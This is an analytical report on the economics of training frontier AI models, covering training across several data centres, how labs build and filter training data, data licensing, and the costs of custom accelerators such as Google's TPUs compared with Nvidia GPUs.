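The largest jobs need more electricity than one building can supply. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes 83,000 Meta GPUs spread over five 30-megawatt buildings. Patel and colleagues report that Google went further early on, training Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres, and that it was connecting three sites in Iowa and Nebraska about 15 miles apart with a fourth about 50 miles away.

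Distance between sites slows communication. Patel and colleagues put a signal's round trip through fibre between the American coasts at 43.2 milliseconds, excluding equipment delays. If each site held complete copies of the model, a single exchange per step would add less than 1% to a seven-second step like MAI-Base-1's. The delay would be much longer if one copy were split between the coasts. MAI-Base-1 has 39 layers of experts, and each sends data out and back twice per step, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. Those 78 round trips would take 3.4 seconds, lengthening each step by almost half.

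A lab that trains across sites has to keep each copy of the model in one place and send only the averaged adjustments over the long links. These links still need enormous capacity. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer called backend aggregation that connects GPUs in different data centres and regions. According to Techstrong IT, it carries 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, within strict limits on distance and delay. Lee and colleagues report that each GB200 GPU in Prometheus has an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection. Even 48 petabits per second would serve only 60,000 of these GPUs at full speed, so a larger job has to keep most of its traffic local.

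Another option is to let each site train for several steps before it exchanges results with the others. This asynchronous training tolerates slower links, but the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the model learn worse. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that all frontier models so far had been trained synchronously, and they expected labs to move towards asynchronous methods. Meta still describes a future Prometheus in which a million GPUs train synchronously.

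Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 at one site with one type of GPU, partly to avoid these complications. A lab with enough power in one place can do the same, so being able to train across sites matters most to labs whose capacity is spread over several locations.

### How much of this a rival can copy

Much of this know-how is public. Microsoft has published its methods in detail, and Hoffman and Smith's *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) includes a checklist from Nvidia engineers. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes automatic health checks, repairs and fault-tolerant training at a company that isn't an AI lab. The 2024 view of Patel and colleagues that publishing on fault tolerance "has effectively stopped" now looks out of date, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may still be keeping their best methods secret.

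Companies can also rent clusters from providers that promise reliability. CoreWeave's *Achieve AI Infrastructure Goodput of up to 96% with 3 Key Strategies* advertises a best case. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* reports 169,800 GPU-hours of stable operation, more than three times Meta's average. But one customer recorded that figure over 56.6 hours on 3,000 GPUs, so it doesn't show how reliable a cluster of 100,000 would be.

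Engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. SemiAnalysis reported in July that some of Meta's chip engineers had left for start-ups, Arm and Nvidia. This is only indirect evidence about the people who run clusters, but there is no obvious reason why they would move less.

Tuning a particular model to particular chips is harder to copy. When Microsoft moved to its fourth design and doubled the cluster to 8,192 GPUs, utilisation dropped from 22% to about 16%, and engineers rewrote parts of the software to raise it to 20%. They made more than twenty such improvements during the project. A rival can read about them, but many apply only to Microsoft's model and Nvidia's GB200, and a new generation of chips brings new problems. Google has an advantage because, as Patel and colleagues point out, it designs its own chips, servers and training software, which makes faults easier to trace.

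Once a cluster works, further gains in goodput matter less than they may seem to. Raising goodput from 80% to 90% gives a lab as much extra training as buying 12.5% more chips, which a rich competitor can do. Getting a new generation of chips to work at all matters more. Meta needed about a year to make Prometheus reliable, and a lab that does this six months before its rivals can use its newest chips for large runs while theirs keep crashing. How soon a lab completes a large run on new hardware is therefore better evidence of this skill than the goodput percentage it publishes.

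## Building the training data

MAI-Base-1 processed 30 trillion tokens in about three weeks. Preparing the tokens was a separate project with its own software, staff and chips, and Microsoft discarded nearly all the web pages it started with. Microsoft AI describes the stages in unusual detail, although it doesn't name all its datasets or suppliers.

### From crawled pages to clean text

Most of the raw data comes from crawling, in which software visits web pages and saves copies. Microsoft's own crawler follows site owners' instructions for crawlers, and the company skips sites on the US government's list of notorious piracy markets.

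| Stage | Pages left in Microsoft's crawl |
|---|---|
| Crawled and converted to text | 1.2 trillion |
| After removing adult, prohibited and blocklisted pages | 794 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 423 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 190 billion, of which 73 billion in English |
| General English pages that passed the quality filters | 4.6 billion |

The last row leaves out science pages, code pages, other languages and selected sites such as Wikipedia, which Microsoft processes separately. Microsoft also put Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through the same steps, which yielded another 2.8 billion general English pages.

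Standard tools for extracting text from web pages remove menus and adverts, but they often lose equations and program code, which Microsoft particularly wanted. For science pages, its engineers wrote their own extractor, which puts equations into one notation and splits each page into sections. A language model then selects which sections to keep, but can't add any words. For Wikipedia, training on the raw markup gave better results than training on the stripped text, even though the markup is about three times as long.

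PDFs need more processing. Microsoft collected about 10 billion, picked out 620 million using filters that need little compute, and ran those through its commercial document-reading service. Books and journals come from publishers and other providers, and engineers have to write import software for each provider. Most of the code comes from public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns. About two thirds of the GitHub text is records of changes programmers made, and about a fifth is complete files. For each change record, the model sees the old version of the files and trains only on the change.

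To judge quality, Microsoft ran a small model over every remaining web page to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content. Other models then used the embedding to score the page for qualities such as educational value, factual reliability and good writing. Microsoft dropped the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages, then applied rules about word counts and punctuation. For code-related pages, it used a larger model as a judge, with instructions tuned on about 2,000 human labels.

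The embedding step gives an idea of how much computing this takes. The small model has 0.6 billion parameters and needs only a forward pass. If the 214 billion or so pages averaged 1,000 tokens each, the step took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the arithmetic in the main pre-training run. At the prices assumed earlier, that would cost around half a million dollars. Staff probably cost more. Microsoft gives no headcount, but people had to build the crawler, write the extractors, read samples by hand, label examples and check who owned the datasets it bought.

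### Removing duplicates and test questions

Duplicate text harms large models more than small ones. A large model can memorise a passage it sees many times, which teaches it little else. Microsoft AI found that removing duplicates improved both the base model's loss and its later scores on reasoning tests.

Exact copies are easy to find because identical pages produce identical digital fingerprints. To find near-copies, the software looks for documents that are at least 80% similar. A further step uses embeddings to find documents written independently but with essentially the same content, such as hundreds of students' answers to one programming exercise. Microsoft keeps only a few from each group.

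Overlap between datasets causes a subtler problem. Microsoft ranks its datasets and keeps a duplicated document only in the highest-ranked one that contains it. Expanding one dataset can therefore remove documents from a lower-ranked one that engineers haven't changed. Engineers running an experiment might then credit the expanded dataset with documents the lab already had.

Labs also have to remove test questions from the training data, because a model trained on the answers will get scores that overstate its ability. Copies of public tests are common on GitHub, often with solutions. Microsoft noticed the problem when data meant to improve coding also raised scores on obscure general knowledge. It now excludes everything from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, along with text that closely matches a test question. It admits that these methods miss some leaks, so it relies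 on private tests for its own decisions and commissions some of them from experts. Outsiders don't have those tests, and should be wary of a base model's public benchmark scores unless the lab explains how it removed the questions.

Open projects do the same work on a smaller budget. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin began with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents and 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates cut 2.13 trillion tokens. Removing every document that shared a 13-word sequence with a test cut another 13.66 billion, about 0.05% of the total. Files labeled as training data sometimes contained a benchmark's test questions, so the labels could not be relied on.

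### Choosing the mixture

A lab then has to decide how much of each kind of text to use. Microsoft first defined its goal as a weighted average of the model's loss on nearly 40 private tests. Code counts for 50% of the average, science and mathematics for 17.5% each, general knowledge for 10% and other languages for 5%. Improving the model in one area eventually makes it worse in another, so choosing the weights is both a business and a technical decision.

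Microsoft trained several thousand small models on different mixtures to find which mixture gave the lowest weighted loss. Engineers first kept the balance between the ten or so broad categories fixed and varied the balance within one of them, for example between code files and records of changes. Then they varied the balance between categories, and repeated both steps several times. They retested the best few mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute, because they had learned from the science-heavy mixture that the best mixture for small models may not be the best for large ones.

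This search may have used more compute than any other part of preparing the data. Training 3,000 models with 1.5 billion active parameters, each on 150 tokens per parameter, would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, as much as MAI-Base-1's main run. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because Microsoft gives only a range of model sizes, from 760 million to 4 billion active parameters. Marin's search was smaller. Held explains that the team sorted documents into 200 groups, by 40 topics and five levels of quality, ran just over 1,000 small training runs, and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from each group's share of the data.

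Microsoft ended up with this mixture:

| Kind of text | Distinct tokens available | Tokens used in training | Share of mixture | Average times shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 3.1% | 1.65 |
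| Other PDFs | 2.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Other web text | 8.1 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Microsoft had far more general web text than it wanted and far too little good mathematics. It trained the model on the same text at most eight times, because each repeat helped less and the model started to memorise. In mid-training it set stricter limits for sources the model seemed to have memorised. Engineers identified these sources by measuring how much of the latest improvement in loss came from tokens that the model now predicted with near certainty.

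Microsoft AI says MAI-Base-2 used 50 trillion tokens and that 18% of its data was image-related. With the old mixture and stock of text, a run of 50 trillion tokens would have used each piece of mathematics 8.8 times, which is over the limit. If 18% of the tokens were image-related, the other 41 trillion would have used it 7.2 times, just within the limit. Microsoft may well have changed both the mixture and the stock, but even a moderately larger run can use up the best material.

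### Two policies on text written by AI

Microsoft tries to keep all AI-written text out of pre-training. It scores web pages with its own detector and drops whole sites when its staff find that AI wrote much of the content. Microsoft believes that imitated abilities are harder to steer and less robust in long reinforcement learning runs, which is also why it refuses to distil other companies' models. The policy also lets Microsoft AI advertise its datasets as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade".

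The rule covers only AI-written text. Microsoft still uses AI to select training data. Models from the Chinese company Alibaba, for example, produced the embeddings and judged the code pages. So another company's models affected which human text MAI-Base-1 learned from, though much less directly than distillation would have.

Arcee instead had an outside company, DatologyAI, prepare all its pre-training data. DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large by having AI rewrite good documents, for example as questions and answers, in a more instructive tone, or with the information packed more densely. About 6.5 trillion of the tokens came from web pages, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code.

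Trinity Large probably didn't train on all of the synthetic tokens prepared for it. Sirovatka and colleagues explain that DatologyAI prepared a mixture of 20 trillion tokens, from which Arcee drew 17 trillion while keeping the mixture's proportions. About 40% of the training text, or 6.8 trillion tokens, would therefore be synthetic. Sirovatka and colleagues say that rewriting makes text more diverse and its information denser and more accessible, and that the project shows carefully made synthetic data can reach the scale frontier models need.

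Rewriting also produces more training data from a small amount of good text. A model probably learns more from five differently worded versions of a proof than from the same version five times. But Microsoft searches for documents with similar meanings and would probably delete most of those versions, so the companies seem to disagree about whether restating an idea adds anything.

Producing synthetic text takes relatively little arithmetic. A model with 10 billion active parameters could generate 8 trillion tokens with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of what Trinity Large's pre-training took, although chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training.

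There seems to be no controlled comparison of the two policies. MAI-Base-1's main run used almost five times as much compute as Trinity Large's, so comparing the finished models wouldn't show which policy works better. Arcee's policy is in tension with its sales pitch, because it is harder to show where training data came from when AI wrote 40% of it.

### What an incumbent already holds

A long-running crawl is less of an advantage than its size suggests. Microsoft's crawl had four times as many pages as Common Crawl, but after cleaning it supplied only 1.6 times as many general English pages. Even that ratio probably overstates the advantage, because Microsoft seems to have removed Common Crawl pages that were already in its own crawl. A newcomer with only Common Crawl would therefore probably keep more than 2.8 billion general English pages. An old crawl is most useful for pages that have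 since disappeared or closed to crawlers, but public archives have kept many of those too.

A search engine also records which pages people choose, and those records could help a lab judge page quality. Microsoft owns Bing, but Microsoft AI doesn't mention using clicks to filter pages.

Owning GitHub also helped Microsoft less than one might expect, because Microsoft trained on public code, and Marin gets similar material from Stack v3, an open dataset. Private code would be an advantage, but Microsoft says it doesn't pre-train on customers' private data unless they have opted in or an agreement covers it.

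Google owns YouTube, a video library that no rival could assemble quickly. YouTube has said that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. If all of it were speech at 150 words a minute, a year's uploads would contain about 3 trillion tokens, a tenth of MAI-Base-1's training text. Much of the video is music, repetition or chatter, so transcripts alone wouldn't change a lab's position much. The pictures may matter more as labs train on more than text.

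User activity is probably the most durable of these assets, although it's more useful for testing and post-training than for pre-training. Microsoft tests its base models on internal code reviews and on people's sessions with its earlier models, neither of which is on the web. A lab with many users can see where its models fail and write training tasks to fix those failures. Rivals can't buy this information, but a newcomer can collect it with one popular product, as Cursor did.

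### Licences, lawsuits and training tasks

Most data contracts are confidential, so only a few prices have become public. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for AI uses of its articles. Reuters had earlier put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year. Each deal covers only one publisher's material, but these sums are comparable to the estimated $36 million to $58 million cost of pre-training MAI-Base-2. The Amazon deal also lets the company show excerpts in its products, so the price isn't purely for training.

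Anthropic paid far more for books. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training on books was fair use under American copyright law but keeping a library of pirated copies was not. On that reasoning, a lab could buy the books and scan them. Half a million books at $30 each would cost $15 million, a hundredth of the settlement. But other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

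Much of the new spending goes into reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a software project with automatic tests, where a model attempts tasks and software grades the results. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is ten times the $100 million that Google reportedly budgeted for science and mathematics questions, but only about a tenth of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. A rich lab can match such a budget, but finding experts and checking their work takes time.

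A respectable corpus can cost much less. Arcee AI spent $20 million on its four models, including the data, so the data alone must have cost well under that.

### How far data protects a leader

Marin is strong evidence that raw text does not protect the leading labs from competitors. Its ten-person team had about 23 trillion tokens after cleaning, four fifths as many as Microsoft, though the two count tokens with different vocabularies. Held says recent open models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so Marin's stock is a normal size.

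Marin depends on a few organisations for most of its tokens, including Nvidia, Hugging Face and the research institute AI2, and its data would become outdated if they stopped publishing. Marin downloads the data from its original publishers each time, so it also loses whatever they withdraw. Stack v3, for example, shrinks a little whenever programmers ask for their code to be removed.

Magic reports that its base model predicted private code, research papers and worked mathematics problems better than any open base model, after a training run that cost about $4 million. Magic is a start-up with no search engine or video library, so a lack of good data probably doesn't keep newcomers from matching the open models. The comparison doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose base models aren't public, so it can't show whether those labs have better data.

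Learning how to choose training text may be harder than obtaining it. Marin has published its code and the results of its mixture experiments, so rivals can start from those. But the results come from small models, and rivals would still have to check them at full size. Microsoft's large-scale comparison of two mixtures took almost as much compute as its main run. A lab with plenty of research compute can run such checks routinely.

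The supply of human text constrains larger runs. With Microsoft's stock of data, its mixture and its limit of showing the model the same text eight times, a run would exhaust the mathematics at about 45 trillion total tokens and the code at about 108 trillion. At MAI-Base-2's ratio of 625 tokens per active parameter, 108 trillion tokens would train a model with 173 billion active parameters, using about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5's run was probably at least that big, so the largest runs are already big enough that Microsoft's recipe would run short of data.

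Labs can still use more training compute by making the model larger instead of adding text. At 150 tokens per parameter, the same 108 trillion tokens would train a model with 720 billion active parameters and use about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. But that model would need about four times as much compute to serve each token. A lab could also accept lower-quality pages, rewrite good ones, as Arcee did, or add images and video. The shortage is worst for labs that train compact models on a lot of text, as Microsoft does, because they use the most text per FLOP.

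## Choosing between custom and general-purpose chips

The price of compute depends partly on whose chips a lab uses. Most labs use general-purpose accelerators, nearly always Nvidia GPUs. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have designed custom accelerators, and Anthropic trains its Claude models on Google's and Amazon's. If custom chips are much cheaper than GPUs, a lab that has them can do more training than a rival with the same budget.

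### Why a customer becomes a chip designer

The simplest reason to use custom chips is Nvidia's profit margin. Patel and colleagues, in a November 2025 article on Google's TPUs, put it at about 75%, which means that something Nvidia makes for $10,000 sells for $40,000. Google also pays a high margin to Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, but that margin is smaller than Nvidia's, and Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches and cables around the chip.

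A company that designs its own chips can also tailor them to its own work. Google connects up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation TPUs, called Ironwood, in one fast network, while Nvidia's racks connect 72 GPUs each. Google's network uses mirrors to redirect light between fibres, so it can route around a failed chip in seconds. Microsoft (2026) similarly argues, in support of its Maia chips, that a company with its own chips, models and applications can design each to suit the others.

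A lab can also fit the model to the chip. An Ironwood chip multiplies matrices on a grid 256 cells wide, and the software pads narrower matrices with zeros. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026), Google engineers changed a small model's attention from 32 parallel heads of width 128 to 16 of width 256. The number of parameters and FLOP stayed the same, but training ran 12.4% faster. The model's loss matched the original's over the first 120 billion tokens, about 2% of a full run.

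A cloud company that buys only from Nvidia has to compete with every other customer for each new generation of GPUs. Designing its own chip would give it a second source, though the same factories often make both.

### Five programmes at the end of 2026

Google started its custom chip programme after calculating in 2013 that it would have to double its data centres to use AI at scale, according to Patel and colleagues. It put its first TPUs into production in 2016. Those only ran trained models, but later generations also train them, and Google has trained every Gemini model on TPUs. Its newly announced eighth generation has separate chips for training and for serving customers.

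Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 (Schultz, *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*). SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2025 that Amazon had long been behind in AI chips but was catching up fast. In April 2026, Amazon said that Trainium2 gave about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs and that Trainium3 improved on that by 30% to 40%. It also said that customers including Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to spend over $225 billion on Trainium.

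*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in SemiAnalysis's independent tests of model serving. Amazon plans to start selling the chips to other companies in 2027, as well as renting them out. The next version, Trainium4, should arrive in the second half of that year, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026). Even so, Amazon says it has the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and will add two million more within two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

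Microsoft is further behind. It introduced its first Maia chip in November 2023, and the second, Maia 200, slipped from mid-2025 to January 2026. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence*, citing The Information, attributes the delay to design changes reportedly demanded by OpenAI, unstable simulations and high turnover among the designers. Microsoft claims Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware it already had. The company plans to deploy Maia 300 from 2027 and make Maia the main system for running the models in its own products, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026).

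Meta first built its custom chips, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA) family, for the recommendation systems that choose adverts and posts. Meta trained its flagship model, Muse Wonder, on Nvidia GPUs, and in late 2025 Patel and colleagues expected Meta to become a large TPU customer. This suggests MTIA was not ready to take over Meta's language model work.

In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled its first chip, Jalapeño, which Broadcom helped develop. OpenAI (2026) says the companies went from first design to sending the chip for manufacture in nine months, partly by using OpenAI's own models. Test chips were already running one of its coding models in the lab, and OpenAI planned the first deployment by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the chip does 13.4 × 10^15 operations a second with 4-bit numbers, slightly less than the 15 × 10^15 of Nvidia's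 Blackwell Ultra. It draws 700 watts, half as much as Nvidia's flagship. But 4-bit numbers may not be precise enough for training.

Maia 300 and Jalapeño, like the first TPU, are designed for serving models. Serving is a sensible place to start because a faulty chip interrupts only a few answers, while in training it can stop the whole run. So at the end of 2026, only Google's and Amazon's chips directly change the cost of training a frontier model. Microsoft's and OpenAI's chips could help indirectly by freeing Nvidia GPUs that now serve customers.

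### What an Ironwood chip costs to run

The most detailed public estimates come from SemiAnalysis, which sells the cost model behind them. They use total cost of ownership, the full hourly cost of a chip, including its purchase, power, networking, data center space and financing.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Google's total cost per Ironwood chip is about 44% lower than the cost per GPU of a GB200 server. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower, so Google pays about 38% less per unit of peak speed (0.56 ÷ 0.9 = 0.62). Outside customers also pay Google's margin, and Patel and colleagues estimated that these customers' hourly cost is up to 30% lower than for a GB200, a saving of up to 22% per unit of peak speed (0.70 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78).

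But the cost of each useful FLOP also depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that it actually does. Patel and colleagues use 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia chips. The table compares a GB200 at 30% with an Ironwood chip at various utilisations.

| Ironwood utilisation | Cost per useful FLOP for Google | Cost per useful FLOP for an outside customer |
|---|---|---|
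| 15% | 24% more | 56% more |
| 20% | 7% less | 17% more |
| 30% | 38% less | 22% less |
| 40% | 53% less | 42% less |

Against the GB200, Ironwood breaks even at about 19% utilisation for Google and about 23% for a customer. Patel and colleagues published lower break-even points, 15% and 19%, because they compared Ironwood with the newer GB300. By their figures, the GB300 costs about a fifth more per hour than the GB200, mostly because of its extra memory, and hardly speeds up training. The GB200 is therefore the tougher comparison for a lab that mainly wants to train models.

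They also thought that Anthropic could reach 40% on TPUs, which would cut its cost per useful FLOP to about half that of a GB300 at 30%. One of their arguments is that Nvidia's peak speeds are inflated. The chips lower their clock speed when they draw too much power, and even in tests designed for maximum output, Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached only between 70% and 80% of the advertised peak. Google designed TPUs for its own use, so it had less reason to exaggerate their speed.

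Google has since reported utilisation figures from Amirkhanyan and colleagues, who measured 44.5% on Ironwood and 57.4% on an older TPU while training a model with 7 billion parameters. So 40% is possible, but such a small model, with every parameter active, is much easier to run efficiently than a frontier one. Microsoft managed only about 20% on Nvidia chips with MAI-Base-1, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, and the same model might do no better on TPUs. Even at low utilisation, an outside customer saves money if its TPUs reach at least 78% of the utilisation its Nvidia chips would have reached.

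### What the 2026 tests measured

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) reported the first outside tests of Ironwood serving a model. The tests ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision on Ironwood and on two types of Nvidia GPU, the B200 and the B300. These are the same GPUs used in the GB200 and GB300, but installed in conventional servers.

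The Ironwood TPU's advantage was largest when the model generated text slowly for many users at once. At 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. At 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost 18.1 cents on Ironwood, 22.2 cents on the B200 and 27.6 cents on the B300.

Most of this gain came from price. In the 20-token test, Ironwood was only 5% faster than the B200, so the 50% advantage implies that its hourly cost was 30% lower. Patel and colleagues had estimated the same discount for outside customers ten months earlier. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because SemiAnalysis measured the speeds but estimated the prices in both articles. The results imply hourly costs of about $1.73 for a B200 and $1.21 for an Ironwood chip that a lab buys, while the firm estimated that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03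 an hour.

Nvidia's chips did better in some of the comparisons. They can serve models in 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood can't do natively, although this reduces quality somewhat. They also lead when separate chips process the prompt and generate the answer, a method called disaggregated serving that Google uses internally but had not yet fully tuned for customers. Ironwood without disaggregated serving was about 30% worse per dollar at medium response times than an Nvidia rack using it. At the setting where Ironwood did best, users also waited longer for the first word, 5.4 seconds compared with 3.8 on the B200.

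The tests cover one model, which Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning for the chip. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to close the remaining gaps within months. Their results are fairly good evidence that TPUs are cheaper for serving, but the tests don't cover training.

### When a design pays for itself

Designing a chip is a fixed cost, so it pays off only if the company uses enough of them:

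Chips needed = design cost ÷ saving per chip over its life

Public figures for chip design costs are poor. In the general technology article *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom*, Mitchell (2026) says that bringing a complex processor to production can cost "hundreds of millions". Suppose the cost is $500 million.

Ironwood's peak speed is 10% below the GB200's, so one hour of Ironwood replaces about $1.56 of B200 time. Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour, a saving of 53 cents, or about $18,000 per chip over four years of constant use. Saving $500 million would therefore take about 27,000 chips. A chip with 30% better performance per dollar, as Microsoft claims for Maia 200, would save about $14,000.

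| Case | Saving per chip over four years | Chips needed for a $500 million design |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Ironwood | $18,000 | 27,000 |
| Chip with 30% better performance per dollar | $14,000 | 36,000 |
| Google's Ironwood, if Nvidia costs 30% less | $2,100 | 240,000 |
| Chip with 30% better performance per dollar, if Nvidia costs 30% less | None | Never pays off |

Google passes every test for building its own chips. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, cites production forecasts of about 4 million TPUs in 2026 and 7 million in 2028. Microsoft was seeking factory capacity for more than 300,000 Maia 300 chips in 2027, according to AskFuzz (2026), which summarises press reports. Making that many chips instead of buying Nvidia's at current prices would recover a $500 million development cost many times over. It would also recover $2 billion, which may be closer to the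 full cost once software, networking and abandoned designs are included.

The last two rows matter most for a company starting now. If Nvidia responds to competition by cutting prices 30%, most of the saving disappears, and a modestly better chip loses money on every hour it runs. The company might still come out ahead because it would also pay less for its Nvidia chips, but then its gain would come more from Nvidia's price cut than from running its own chip.

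### Anthropic's million TPUs

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, and that it expected well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. It gave price and efficiency as reasons for expanding its use of TPUs, and said it would keep using Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. A million Ironwood TPUs would have nearly twice the computing power that Anthropic is estimated to have had for all purposes at the end of 2025.

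Patel and colleagues estimated how the deal divides:

| | Bought | Rented |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Value | About $10 billion | About $42 billion |
| Value per chip | $25,000 | $70,000 |
| Who supplies them | Broadcom, as finished racks | Google's cloud business |
| Where they run | Sites set up for Anthropic | Google's data centres |

Renting looks nearly three times as expensive, but the rent also covers the building, electricity, maintenance, financing and Google's profit. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic pays $1.60 per chip-hour. At that price, $42 billion would rent 600,000 chips for almost exactly five years, so the two estimates are consistent if the contract runs that long. They also fit the $49 billion rise in Google's reported backlog of cloud orders that quarter.

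Anthropic needs somewhere to put the chips it buys. Fluidstack, a small cloud company, installs and looks after them in data centres from TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two firms that started out mining cryptocurrency. Such firms already had electricity connections, which were scarce. Google promised to pay Fluidstack's rent if Fluidstack couldn't. Google needed partners like these because many of the other small cloud companies have Nvidia as an investor and, as Patel and colleagues point out, have a strong incentive to avoid rival chips.

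Google had made Anthropic more likely to use its TPUs by investing in the company early, accepting no voting rights and a 15% limit on its stake. Anthropic had also hired engineers who knew TPUs from their time at Google.

### The claim that OpenAI saved 30%

Patel and colleagues also claim that OpenAI saved about 30% on its whole Nvidia fleet without using any TPUs. They argue that OpenAI could credibly threaten to switch, so Nvidia offered it better terms. Nvidia offered to invest in OpenAI instead of cutting prices, because lower margins would have alarmed its shareholders.

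The size of the claim is plausible. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a one-gigawatt data centre costs, and a larger share of what Nvidia receives.

But selling shares to Nvidia saves OpenAI money only if Nvidia overpaid for them or if nobody else would have bought them on such terms. If Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $10 billion, OpenAI has sold part of itself at a fair price and still pays full price for its chips. The agreement was also a letter of intent, so the saving was still a projection when Patel and colleagues described it as already made.

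Patel and colleagues also do not show that TPUs were the cause. Nvidia had other reasons to help a huge customer pay for its chips, and OpenAI was already working with Broadcom on its own chip by then. Their claim is best read as an estimate of how much financing Nvidia was willing to provide, with a reasonable guess about why.

Bargaining power probably helped OpenAI somewhat. A threat to switch works only if the lab could actually switch, and OpenAI has since made its threat more believable by committing to use Trainium and building Jalapeño. A smaller lab that has written all its software for Nvidia can't credibly make that threat, so rivals that buy the same chips may pay quite different prices.

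### Software lock-in

Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and on open libraries built around it. A lab that changes chips has to rewrite and retune the routines that do most of the arithmetic, and then check that the new system still trains the same model.

The reproduction of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, illustrates the work involved in switching frameworks. Amirkhanyan and colleagues converted the model from PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, to JAX, which Google favours. They started from the same initial parameters and tracked the original loss over 5.9 trillion tokens. A bug in the data-loading software led their version to memorise text, which made it seem to beat the original at one point. Only tests on held-out data revealed the problem.

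Ibarra and colleagues call TPUs "picky" because some model designs use their 256-wide grid inefficiently. A model whose attention parts are 64 numbers wide, such as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, can use at most a quarter of the grid for that work. The same design loses almost no efficiency on Nvidia's chips, which multiply in smaller blocks. A model that suits the TPU takes weeks to tune, while one that doesn't may need new low-level software to match Nvidia's performance.

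Whether this effort pays off depends on scale. A lab renting 1,000 Ironwood chips at $1.60 an hour spends $14 million a year. If that is 22% less than it would spend on GPUs, it saves about $4 million, enough to pay perhaps four engineers $1 million each. By the same calculation, Anthropic saves about $2.4 billion a year on its 600,000 rented chips and can afford a large team. Small labs therefore have much less financial reason than large ones to move away from CUDA.

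Google is trying to make switching to its TPUs easier. Meta researchers used TPUs from 2020 to 2023, but PyTorch ran so awkwardly on them that Meta cancelled the contracts. Google has since built TorchTPU, which lets PyTorch treat a TPU much like any other chip, and planned to publish it in October 2026. But as of late 2025, Google had not open-sourced the compiler that turns programs into TPU instructions or its software for training across several TPU networks, so outside users struggled to find the causes of errors. A lab that tunes everything for TPUs could also end up depending on Google instead of Nvidia.

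### Delay, factories and wrong guesses

Custom chips often arrive later than Nvidia's. The sixth-generation TPU came close to the H100's speed two years after the H100 appeared, and Ironwood became generally available about a year after Blackwell. If Nvidia's performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates, a one-year delay cuts a custom chip's cost advantage per unit of speed from 38% to about 7%. Microsoft's delay of some months with Maia 200 was therefore more serious than it might seem.

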